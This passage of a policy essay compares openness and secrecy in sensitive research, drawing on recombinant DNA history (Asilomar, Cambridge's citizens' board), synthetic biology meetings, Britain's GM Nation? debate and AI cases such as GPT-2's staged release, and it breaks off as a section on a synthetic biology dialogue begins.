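# Open and closed approaches to sensitive research: what genetically modified crops and synthetic biology suggest for AI

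## What can be open or closed in sensitive research

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for good but can also cause serious harm. Findings about how a virus spreads between mammals, for example, may help both vaccine makers and someone who wants to start an epidemic. Scientists who do such work have to decide how much of it to publish, whom to consult and what to tell the public about their own conduct. Biologists have argued over these decisions since the 1970s, when they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and AI developers have since taken up many of the same arguments.

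"Dual use" also has an older meaning in export regulations, where it refers to goods with both civil and military applications. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) distinguish this from the sense now usual in research policy, in which the same piece of work could bring both large benefits and large harms, whoever uses it. They take their definition from a 2004 report of the US National Research Council. It covers, roughly, research that could plausibly yield knowledge or products that someone could use directly against public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Scale also matters to them. A kitchen knife can kill, but it would be strange to blame its manufacturer for knife crime.

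Governments can also decide that some research should not happen at all. In July 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 policy on overseeing dual-use research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the preparedness agency of the US health department. The policy text, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), defines two categories of highest risk. "Dangerous gain-of-function research" makes a biological agent more dangerous, and under the policy it should receive no support at home or abroad. "International research of concern" is risky work in other countries.

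Most of the precedents come from two fields of biology, genetically modified crops and synthetic biology. A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another organism. Some maize and cotton varieties, for example, carry a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. Companies began selling GM crops widely in the 1990s, and the crops met strong public opposition in much of Europe. Opponents worried about food, the countryside and the power of seed companies, and few feared that someone would use published research to build a weapon. GM crops therefore provide useful evidence on whom to consult and what to disclose, but very little on whether withholding a method keeps it from people who would misuse it.

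Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, genomes or cells by engineering methods. British policy now often calls it "engineering biology". The maker of a GM crop typically adds a gene or two to an existing plant, whereas a synthetic biologist may write long stretches of DNA from scratch or assemble a system from parts listed in a catalogue. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that one such catalogue, the Registry of Standard Biological Parts, encouraged amateurs to build biological systems themselves and gave them easy access to the tools. Misuse is a much more direct worry in synthetic biology than it was with GM crops.

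### Three separate choices

Whether a field should be "open" or "closed" is more than one question, because "open" has many senses. For *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) gathered the records of 224,123 academic articles about things called open, from open surgery to open trade, and used software that groups texts by topic to identify 98 distinct concepts. They sorted these into three themes: interaction between inside and outside, freedom, and inclusiveness. Being able to obtain something is different from having a say in it, and debates about AI have mostly focused on the first.

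In sensitive research it helps to keep three choices apart:

- Openness of content is how much technical detail researchers release, when and to whom. The detail may be a method, a data set, a genetic sequence or a model's weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training.
- Openness of deliberation is a question of who takes part when people discuss and decide the risks and aims of a line of research.
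- Openness of conduct is how fully a developer tells the public what it is doing, what it is selling and what it has done wrong.

A developer can withhold a dangerous system and still be open about having done so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) relies on this distinction, treating openness about "beliefs, actions, and plans" as critical to trust while advising developers to be wary of releasing private data or systems that are easy to misuse. The practices it recommends include explaining a decision not to publish and letting outside visitors into the laboratory.

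A company can also be open about a model's content but disclose little about how it monitors the model after release. The Chinese company DeepSeek is unusually open about content, since anyone can download the weights of its language model R1. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Seven of these concern monitoring after release, including whether the company discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse. DeepSeek scored zero on these seven, while Writer, an American company that does not release the weights of its main model, scored 86 per cent. DeepSeek had not submitted a report, so the researchers searched for public information themselves. The zero means that they found no adequate disclosure, but DeepSeek may still monitor its models. Even R1's content is only partly open,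 because DeepSeek discloses how much data it trained the model on but does not release that data or explain how to reproduce it.

### How true information can do harm

The case for closing anything rests on the idea of an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or enable someone else to cause it. His examples of a "data hazard" are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An "idea hazard" can arise without such detail, since a capable team that knows only that a fission bomb is possible may be able to work out the rest. An "attention hazard" can arise even from facts already in print, because an adversary has countless ways of doing harm, and public discussion of the worst ones helps the adversary find them sooner.

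Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project wrote two papers in 2019 on how to publish machine-learning research that people might misuse. The longer paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), loosely adapts Bostrom's scheme and adds the "product hazard", meaning finished software that a person with little skill can use immediately.

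Deleting a paper's methods section reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Open deliberation requires talking about the danger in public, which can create an attention hazard. Ovadya and Whittlestone note, for example, that publicity about voice cloning may alert fraudsters to it, yet without some public concern telephone companies may never make it harder to fake a caller's number. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression also often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is worth pursuing. He listed possible harms without estimating how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of publishing, so his list does not by itself justify any particular restriction.

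### Two principles in one declaration

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) starts from a conflict between two principles in the Montréal Declaration (2018), a list of ten ethical principles for AI from a project at the Université de Montréal. Under the principle of democratic participation, AI research should remain "open and accessible to all", but under the prudence principle, it is prudent to restrict "open access and public dissemination" when misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable.

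Whittlestone and Ovadya left off the last words of the second principle, which restricts public dissemination of an AI system's "algorithm" rather than of research in general. A group might therefore honour both principles by publishing its findings and withholding the working system. This is harder than it looks, because the glossary of the Montréal Declaration defines an algorithm as a method of solving a problem, and in machine learning the method is often what a paper reports. The drafters expected such conflicts and asked readers to let each principle limit the others. When they called for public access to the code that authorities use for decisions, they made an exception for algorithms that would be seriously dangerous if misused.

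A bigger difficulty is that the prudence clause applies only where misuse has "a high probability of occurrence". Much of the worry about engineered viruses concerns events that are unlikely in any given year but would be catastrophic. Read literally, the clause gives no reason to restrict anything in such cases.

The Montréal Declaration leans towards openness on deliberation and conduct. It states that citizens should have the opportunity and skills to deliberate on public AI systems that significantly affect their lives, and that institutions and businesses in dangerous sectors should share with the world the errors and flaws they discover. The drafting was also open, as the organisers held 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders.

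### Content, timing and distribution

Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that "publish or withhold" describes the options poorly. They break a release into content (what goes out), timing (when) and distribution (to whom), and their companion paper lists the possibilities under each. They do not take a side in the debate over openness.

Researchers can release anything from a complete system that anyone can run, through source code, training data and trained models, to a paper that describes only the concept. They can publish at once, set a later date that leaves time to prepare defences, review the risk every couple of months, or wait for an event such as another group's replication of the work. In a staged release, the developer releases successively more powerful versions and can watch the effects of each before releasing the next. Developers can give access to everyone, to applicants they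 approve one by one, to people who have passed an audit, or to a circle of research groups that trust one another. Managed access is the general name for arrangements that give only checked users access to sensitive data or tools, under conditions.

A developer who has held something back can release it later, but nobody can recall a tool once it is cheap, easy to use and in many hands. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet". It favours caution at the start but does not show how long the caution should last, and a delay that nobody reviews amounts to secrecy.

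Researchers already choose which parts of their work to release, whatever they say about openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few AI laboratories always publish runnable systems, and many leave out the models, data and code needed for easy replication. Their reasons are often practical or commercial. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) likewise describes the choice as a strategic calculation that depends on business models, regulatory pressure and long-term positioning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company withheld a model for safety or for profit unless the company discloses how it decided.

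### What people disagree about

Some people value openness for its own sake, and no estimate of risk will change their minds. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that in most cases the disagreement stems from more specific beliefs, which they group into beliefs about risks, efficacy and future needs.

Publishing research can give malicious users a capability, while restricting it can leave control over AI with a few wealthy laboratories and nations. Sceptics argue that restriction will not work if enough groups want a technology, because one of them will build and release it anyway. The usual reply, drawn from computer security, is that even a restriction that is bound to fail eventually may buy time for a defence. Security researchers routinely delay announcing a flaw until someone has had time to repair it. Someone who expects AI systems to soon become much more dangerous has reason to build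 careful release habits now, even if present systems do not require them.

The crux seems to be whether restriction works. More evidence of danger will not persuade someone who thinks it never does. Past cases can also tell us most about this belief, because we can examine whether a delay achieved anything. The argument about future needs has changed most since 2019, when the two researchers were thinking mainly of fake voices and faces. By 2025, as Wan and colleagues record, several companies had indicated that they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before they could release a model.

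All of this concerns content, but Whittlestone and Ovadya's proposed remedy for concentrated power depends on deliberation and conduct. They want established procedures and institutions to govern publication decisions, so that the decisions are legitimate and laboratories cannot use the threat of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They also ask who should be involved in those decisions, but do not answer the question.

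### Four positions and six cases

Two of the main positions answer that question about deliberation:

- Experts should deliberate first, because they understand the risks and can speak freely and act quickly among themselves.
- The public should take part early, while it can still change the aims of a technology and not merely react to a finished product.

The other two concern content:

- Researchers should restrict the technical details that would most help someone to do harm.
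- Researchers should publish openly, because others can then check the work, build defences and share in the benefits.

A person can consistently want one part of sensitive research to be open and another to be closed. For example, they might think that the public should debate the aims of virus research but that only vetted laboratories should be allowed to read its methods.

Several cases recur in the argument. Asilomar was a conference on gene splicing. The bird flu papers described viruses that scientists had altered to spread between mammals. Participants at the Harvard meeting discussed building a human genome from scratch. Mirror life is hypothetical life made of mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. GPT-2 was a language model from the company OpenAI.

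| Case | Content | Deliberation | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Open: participants published their safety recommendations | Mostly closed: invited scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists | Open: scientists had announced their own pause in some experiments |
| GM crops in Europe, 1990s | Mixed: companies patented methods but kept some data confidential | Mostly closed until products were on sale | Mixed: some products carried labels and others did not |
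| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Closed for some months, then open | Mostly closed: advisory boards and expert meetings | Mostly open: scientists spoke of the results before publication |
| Harvard meeting, 2016 | Closed on the day; the plan appeared in print weeks later | Closed: by invitation only | Closed at first: organisers asked guests not to talk to the press |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Mostly open: a long public assessment of the risks | Closed at first, wider after publication | Private during the assessment, open afterwards |
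| GPT-2, 2019 | Staged: smaller versions first, the full model later that year | Mostly closed: the company made the decision | Open: the company announced the decision and gave reasons |

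## The case for letting experts deliberate first

Some people argue that specialists should discuss a possible danger among themselves before a wider debate begins. They are usually thinking of a situation in which someone in a laboratory has noticed the danger, nobody yet knows whether it is real, and colleagues are about to start the next experiments.

One reason to let experts deliberate first is that scientists will more readily admit ignorance, or tell a friend that his experiment looks reckless, without an audience. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on gene splicing limited attendance partly because they wanted "the most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks", as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues put it in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*.

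The questions are also technical. A vote among citizens cannot settle whether a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium would survive in a human intestine and pass a new gene to other bacteria there. Experts can act quickly too. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who chaired the Asilomar organising committee, later argued that speed was part of the conference's success, because the scientists had dealt with the issue before "an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed" (Berg 2004, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

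Finally, private discussion can spare the public needless alarm. The best example is a smaller meeting held at Asilomar in January 1973. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes it; Donald Fredrickson later directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. About 100 scientists, with no press invited, examined whether the viruses in their laboratories could cause cancer in people. The question was alarming because several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The scientists found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer, and one participant recalled that they felt "less concerned" afterwards. They then published the proceedings.

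### From a telephone call to a pause

In 1971 Berg was planning to join DNA from the same monkey virus to bacterial genes and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step.

Two years later, a newly isolated enzyme had made it much easier to splice DNA from different sources. Scientists who heard about this at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the hazards, and agreed to publish their request. According to Fredrickson, this took about half an hour on the last morning.

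Berg led the committee, which met for one day in April 1974. Its recommendations appeared that July as a letter in *Science*, signed by 11 scientists. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
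- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells.

They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compared it to 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Unlike the physicists, who restricted what they published, the biologists stopped doing certain experiments and announced it at a press conference.

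### Who went to Asilomar and what they discussed

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg asked others for suggestions, but he decided the final invitation list. About 90 of the scientists were American and another 60 came from 12 other countries. A few lawyers also attended. Fredrickson counts 16 journalists, while the organisers' report gives 21 people from the news media in a total of 155.

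The journalists agreed not to file stories until the conference was over. The organisers taped the sessions for an archive and offered to switch off the recorder for any speaker who asked, but nobody did. People still spoke bluntly. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause, and the organiser Maxine Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, challenged one panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They all conceded, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little experience.

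These exchanges suggest that an embargo can protect candour about as well as excluding reporters. They also weaken the experts' claim to competence, because the people who knew most about splicing genes knew less about epidemics than others did.

The agenda was limited to whether the experiments might endanger laboratory workers, the public or the environment, and how to reduce that danger. Participants did not discuss biological warfare, gene therapy, genetic screening or the environmental effects of genetically modified crops. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, call the omission of ethics and law "deliberate". They explain that there was too little time and that it seemed premature to discuss applications that were still speculative.

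On the third day, copies of an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group, circulated among the participants. The letter's signatories, who included molecular biologists, did not believe that their own profession could regulate the work wisely by itself, and they wanted the pause to continue until the public could take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

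That evening the lawyers told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say. One of them described the law of negligence and briefly suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. Some of their agreement came from fear of being regulated by others, though agreement among experts is usually taken as a sign that the evidence was persuasive.

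The organisers wrote a statement overnight and had until noon to get it approved. When Berg called the final vote, Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of gene splicing, protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people, including Watson, voted against the statement.

### Matching experiments to containment

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the rule that containment should match the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as air locks and filtered air, or biological, which meant using bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment at the conference, and some participants worked late that night to design a safer virus for carrying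 genes into bacteria.

The organisers defined four levels of containment and assigned types of experiment to them.

| Level | Meant for | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
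| Low | New combinations that should not make an organism more harmful | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
| Moderate | Work that might produce an agent able to cause disease or disturb ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria and carriers | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria |
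| High | Work whose results could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms | Some work with organisms that cause disease |

Scientists were to defer a few experiments that were too dangerous for any of these levels: work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. The organisers called all the assignments provisional and expected to revise them as knowledge improved.

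The new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Supporters of expert deliberation can fairly cite this as proof that it can produce rules quickly. NIH then spent more than a year writing its own guidelines and took public comments on them. The version it issued in June 1976 was stricter than the conference had recommended, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so a company spending its own money did not have to follow them.

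NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. By 1995 most such experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer reported that millions of them had caused no documented harm to public health. They credit guidelines that started strict and could be loosened as evidence came in. By their own account, though, the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right, so this record cannot show that the conference majority judged the danger well. Fredrickson would exclude later outcomes altogether, because he thinks a decision has to be judged by what people knew at the time. That seems fair, and it means that neither admirers nor critics of the conference can use those outcomes to support their case.

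### The objection that the organisers chose the questions

Asilomar's critics mostly accept that the scientists were sincere, but object that a small group chose both the participants and the questions, which limited the possible answers. GMWatch (2025), a website critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as writing that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who attended, said in the year of the conference that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social or ethical implications, as quoted by Inf'OGM (2025), a French news site on genetic engineering. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, thought the conference lacked "ecologists with a global point of view".

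Berg replies that those possibilities were far off and that people would deal with them once they became imminent. That is a reasonable answer for a meeting of three and a half days, but someone still has to take up the postponed questions. In the summary statement, the organisers proposed yearly workshops to reassess the hazards but no equivalent for the ethical questions.

The most instructive challenge came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory for gene splicing. In June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then called a public hearing, and residents packed City Hall, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that at a second hearing in July the council voted five to four for a three-month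 moratorium. The moratorium covered only experiments in NIH's two highest containment classes, and the council later extended it.

The council also asked for a citizens' review board. Some people wanted supporters and opponents of the research to sit on it together, but the city manager rejected that plan, according to his letter to the council in City of Cambridge (1976). The board's seven members were residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. None had experience in biology research, according to Cambridge Day, and they heard both sides, like a jury. They took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

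The council turned nearly all of their recommendations into law the next month. The new rules banned experiments too dangerous for the second-highest class of laboratory and had a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee oversee the rest, The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported at the time.

The Cambridge case complicates the argument for both sides. People without training reached almost the same verdict as the specialists, so technical difficulty is a weak reason to exclude citizens who have 100 hours to spend. But they started from rules that experts had already drafted, and the scientists had to suspend their riskier work for at least six months. Including citizens also did not by itself broaden the agenda. The board considered the same question as the conference, whether the work was safe. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was a young researcher there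 at the time, says that almost all of the worry was about accidental release and that people ignored deliberate misuse.

A public quarrel followed the closed conference and, in Fredrickson's account, lasted half a decade and reached Congress. We cannot know whether a more open meeting would have prevented it. Berg and Singer think that public debate eventually helped, because it built support for the cautious approach and the United States avoided restrictive national legislation.

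### Synthetic biologists propose to govern themselves

Berg recommended the Asilomar model for only some disputes. He thought it worked because the scientists raised the alarm themselves, the public had not yet taken sides, and the participants all wanted the research to continue. He expected it to fail over stem cells or GM crops, where commercial interests are larger and people disagree about values. Religious disagreements, for example, are harder to resolve at a conference than differences over estimates of risk.

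Synthetic biologists tried something similar two years later, but they faced organised opposition. They planned to vote on resolutions about safety and security at the Synthetic Biology 2.0 conference in Berkeley, California, in May 2006. Thirty-eight civil society groups signed an open letter against the plan, according to ETC Group (2006), a campaign organisation that monitors new technologies and was one of the signatories. The groups asked the scientists to abandon self-governance and join a global public debate. "Scientists creating new life forms cannot be allowed to act as judge and jury," said Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, another campaign group.

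GMWatch's *Global coalition sounds the alarm on synthetic biology* (2006) reported the coalition's view that Asilomar had been the wrong approach in 1975 and that the Berkeley plan was the wrong approach now. Jim Thomas of ETC Group said the scientists worried about "evildoers" but overlooked the chance that members of their own community might fail to control or predict what they made. If the scientists all shared this oversight, their expertise would do little to correct it.

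The scientists posted a revised draft of their declaration online on 29 May and took comments until 7 June, according to OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006). Anyone could comment on the page or write to Drew Endy, then a bioengineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In a response printed by Salon (2007), ETC Group praised Endy for answering its questions openly but rejected the claim that synthetic biology was one of the most open and self-critical fields ever. The two sides used "open" differently. Endy promoted open-source biology, in which researchers share their tools and designs, and he willingly told critics what the field was doing. The signatories wanted to help decide whether the field should regulate itself at all, and they could not do that by commenting on a finished draft for nine days.

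### A closed meeting at Harvard

Ten years later Endy himself objected to a closed meeting. On 10 May 2016 about 150 scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs met by invitation at Harvard to discuss building a complete human genome from chemicals. The genome would go into cells in a dish, and nobody proposed to make a person. The organisers, who included Church, kept out almost all journalists and asked attendees not to discuss the meeting publicly for the time being.

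Three weeks after the meeting, a synthetic biologist wrote in The Conversation, drawing on accounts from people who had been invited, that the organisers had originally intended to stream it live and had submitted a paper on the project to a journal. Days before the event, they learned that the paper would be late. Church told the news site STAT that the editors wanted more on the project's ethical, social and legal aspects. Under the journal's rules, the organisers could not discuss the paper until it was published, so they closed the meeting and recorded it on video. They also told guests by email that people could now "speak freely and candidly" without fear of being misquoted.

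The organisers were originally willing to broadcast everything, so the argument about candour came later. An embargo is also a poor reason for excluding reporters, since journalists at Asilomar sat through the whole conference under one. Church himself told STAT that he was not sure it had been the best idea.

Endy and Laurie Zoloth, a scholar of religion and bioethics, published *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?* (2016) on the day of the meeting. They objected to the secrecy, and also wrote that the original invitation had focused on "deliverables and industry involvement" and that most of the first participants had a material interest in going ahead. They wanted an open discussion beforehand of whether the project was morally right, with theologians, philosophers and long-standing critics of synthetic biology taking part from the start.

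They also argued on practical grounds that synthesizing less controversial genomes would be more useful and would lower the cost of making DNA just as well. They recalled that after scientists built a polio virus from scratch in 2002, policymakers cancelled public funding for unrelated work on DNA synthesis. Endy had a personal interest in the question, since he and Church had co-founded a company that makes DNA.

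The organisers published their plan in *Science* that June under the name Genome Project-write. In 2018 its leaders chose a narrower first goal, making human cells that resist viruses. Endy and Zoloth had asked about that idea in 2016, because someone might respond by designing viruses to overcome the resistance.

A private meeting is easier to defend when its members later publish their reasoning, because without that reasoning outsiders have to guess at their motives. After Asilomar, outsiders could read why the scientists thought caution necessary, which experiments they ranked as riskier and what they did not know. Reporters who had watched the arguments could check the official version against their notes. The organisers never published the full proceedings, but what they did publish gave critics specific claims to dispute, and the Cambridge board could test the rules that were later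 based on it. The scientists who assessed mirror life in private also published their reasons afterwards.

The Harvard meeting falls somewhere in between. The organisers published the paper within weeks, which cleared up much of the mystery about what they wanted to do. But Endy and Zoloth had asked who should decide whether to do it, and publishing a plan to proceed could not answer that question.

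### The fiftieth anniversary

Asilomar has become a standard example of responsible science, and AI researchers met there in 2017 to write principles for their own field. In February 2025, Endy and the historian Luis Campos of Rice University brought 300 people from six continents to the site for a four-day summit, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The numbers come from *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

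The agenda was far broader than in 1975. Participants discussed the use of AI in biology, cells built from scratch, the release of engineered organisms into the environment and how to think about the future of biotechnology. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) records that one group worked on Indigenous biotechnologies and produced its own statement. Modesta Abugu (2025), a young researcher, wrote that the summit had profoundly changed her scientific outlook and convinced her that ethics and equity belong at the centre of the field. Inclusion still had limits. A participant writing about the summit for ISAAA AfriCenter felt privileged to be "among the few Africans" there.

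During the summit, civil society groups and some scientists and academics issued an open statement. They disputed the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals the summit might produce and warned against letting scientists regulate themselves, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). The wider guest list did not answer this objection, because the critics questioned the authority of such a gathering, however varied its members.

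The summit's organisers claimed less authority than their predecessors had exercised in 1975. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, participants drafted statements called "entreaties", and any that at least 30 of them agreed to sign could go into the public collection. Thirty was a tenth of the summit, so a published entreaty may not show what the rest thought. In June 2025 Rice University released 27 entreaties, on subjects including mirror life, and its library holds them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public, according to its *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The 1975 participants had produced a single text on a much narrower question, and a federal committee was using it as interim rules a day later.

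## The case for involving the public early

The groups that criticised both Asilomar meetings wanted people outside science to help decide what scientists should pursue. The value of involving the public depends partly on why people object to new technologies. If they do not understand the science, a good explanation should be enough, and a debate beforehand would mostly spread confusion. But more explanation will not help if they are worried about who will profit or who will be harmed by mistakes. In that case, someone needs to listen to them while the plans can still change.

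### The deficit model and its critics

Sociologists call the first view the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology, or disagree with officials about it, because they lack knowledge.

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, did much to discredit this view. His best-known case concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after rain carried fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto their hills in 1986. Government scientists expected a ban on selling the sheep to last about three weeks because they assumed the soil would bind the radioactive caesium, as lowland clay does. But the caesium stayed available to plants in the peaty hill soil, and the restrictions lasted for years on some farms. The farmers came to distrust official advice because they had seen confident predictions fail and the scientists had ignored the farmers' knowledge of their own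 land and animals.

In 1992 Wynne described official beliefs about the public as "misunderstood misunderstandings". In *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat to Synthetic Biology* (2015), the sociologist Claire Marris argues that these beliefs have survived decades of contrary evidence. Opinion polls have repeatedly failed to show that attitudes improve steadily with knowledge. One American polling firm asked people about synthetic biology, gave them a short description with possible benefits and risks, and asked again. Fewer people said they had no opinion the second time, but the sample as a whole became slightly more negative. The pollsters first called the second set of answers "informed views", then renamed them "post-information views" when the pattern grew stronger in a later round.

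In Britain, the change in official thinking owed much to "mad cow disease", a cattle disease that caused a food safety crisis in the mid-1990s. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) calls it a turning point for British science policy. In 2000 a House of Lords committee described a "crisis of trust" and recommended more openness. Officials who had previously worried that the public lacked knowledge now worried that it lacked trust, but they still saw the problem as lying with the public.

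### Three reasons to consult, and when to do it

Upstream engagement means consulting the public while the aims of a technology can still be changed. The term compares a technology's development to a river, with research funding near the source and finished products near the mouth. Advocates accept that early on, nobody knows much about what a technology will do, so there is little definite to discuss. But by the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories and farmers have bought seed, and changing course is expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980.

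Some people favour consultation because they think the public has a right to it. The public pays for much of the research and lives with the results, and when the science is uncertain, experts have to rely partly on their own values. Rowe and colleagues point out that those values are not inherently more valid than anyone else's. Most people seem to favour involving the public. When the polling company MORI interviewed 1,363 people across Britain in 2003, 81 per cent thought the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, according to MORI's *GM Food*. Only 45 per cent wanted to be consulted personally, and 31 per cent did not.

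A second reason is that consultation improves decisions, because people outside the laboratory, such as the Cumbrian farmers, know things that experts do not. The third is that consultation wins acceptance. A government that decides without public support risks boycotts, disruption and further distrust.

These reasons can coexist until a consultation turns people against the technology. An organiser who believes the public has a right to a say, or who wants a better decision, can treat that as a useful result. One who wanted acceptance will think the consultation has failed and may be tempted to run the next one differently.

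### "GM Nation?"

By 2003 the European dispute over GM food had been going on for years, and campaigners had attacked trial fields in Britain. The government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An advisory commission on farm biotechnology, with members from several sides of the argument, had recommended a public debate that would "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist". The government agreed in July 2002. It also ordered separate reviews of the science and the economics.

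The organisers began with nine discussion workshops in late 2002. Eight of them consisted of people who had not been active on the issue, and the organisers used what these people raised to shape the main debate. This ran for six weeks in June and July 2003 and had several parts:

- Anyone could attend the open meetings. Six large ones attracted about 1,000 people in total, and local authorities and voluntary groups held more than 600 others.
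- A website offered background material and drew over 24,000 visitors.
- People could fill in a questionnaire on paper or online, and 36,553 did.
- Ten closed groups, with 77 members recruited to reflect a cross-section of the population, met twice. In the two weeks between meetings they looked into the subject for themselves and kept diaries.

According to the final report, the public was generally uneasy about GM crops, mistrusted both government and multinational companies, and gave little support to early commercial growing. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that people's concern grew and their attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the issue.

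*Achieving public dialogue*, an Open University course on public engagement with science, reports that most members of the closed groups had no fixed position. They wanted to delay GM crops, whereas just over half of the people in the open debate wanted none grown in Britain under any circumstances. During their two weeks of reading, the closed groups became more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones, and more worried about the risks. The deficit model cannot easily explain why the same people became more worried as they learned more.

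Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, found that participants in the meetings they studied enjoyed them and generally thought them fair, but judged that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize, under conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. It based these decisions largely on field trials of how each crop affected farmland wildlife. The company that owned the maize withdrew it within weeks, so farmers did not grow it.

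Part of the trouble was that the debate had no settled purpose. Its steering board had not given the evaluators a final list of objectives by the first workshop, and they found most of the eventual objectives unclear or impossible to measure. In *On evaluating the GM Nation?* they also blamed political pressure and a shortage of time, money and expertise in designing such events.

### The synthetic biology dialogue

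Six years later, two British public funders of science tried consulting people much earlier in a technology's development. They were the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for biology, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC). The two councils hired the research agency TNS-BMRB to run a dialogue on synthetic biology when few products existed and no decision about commercial sale was pending.

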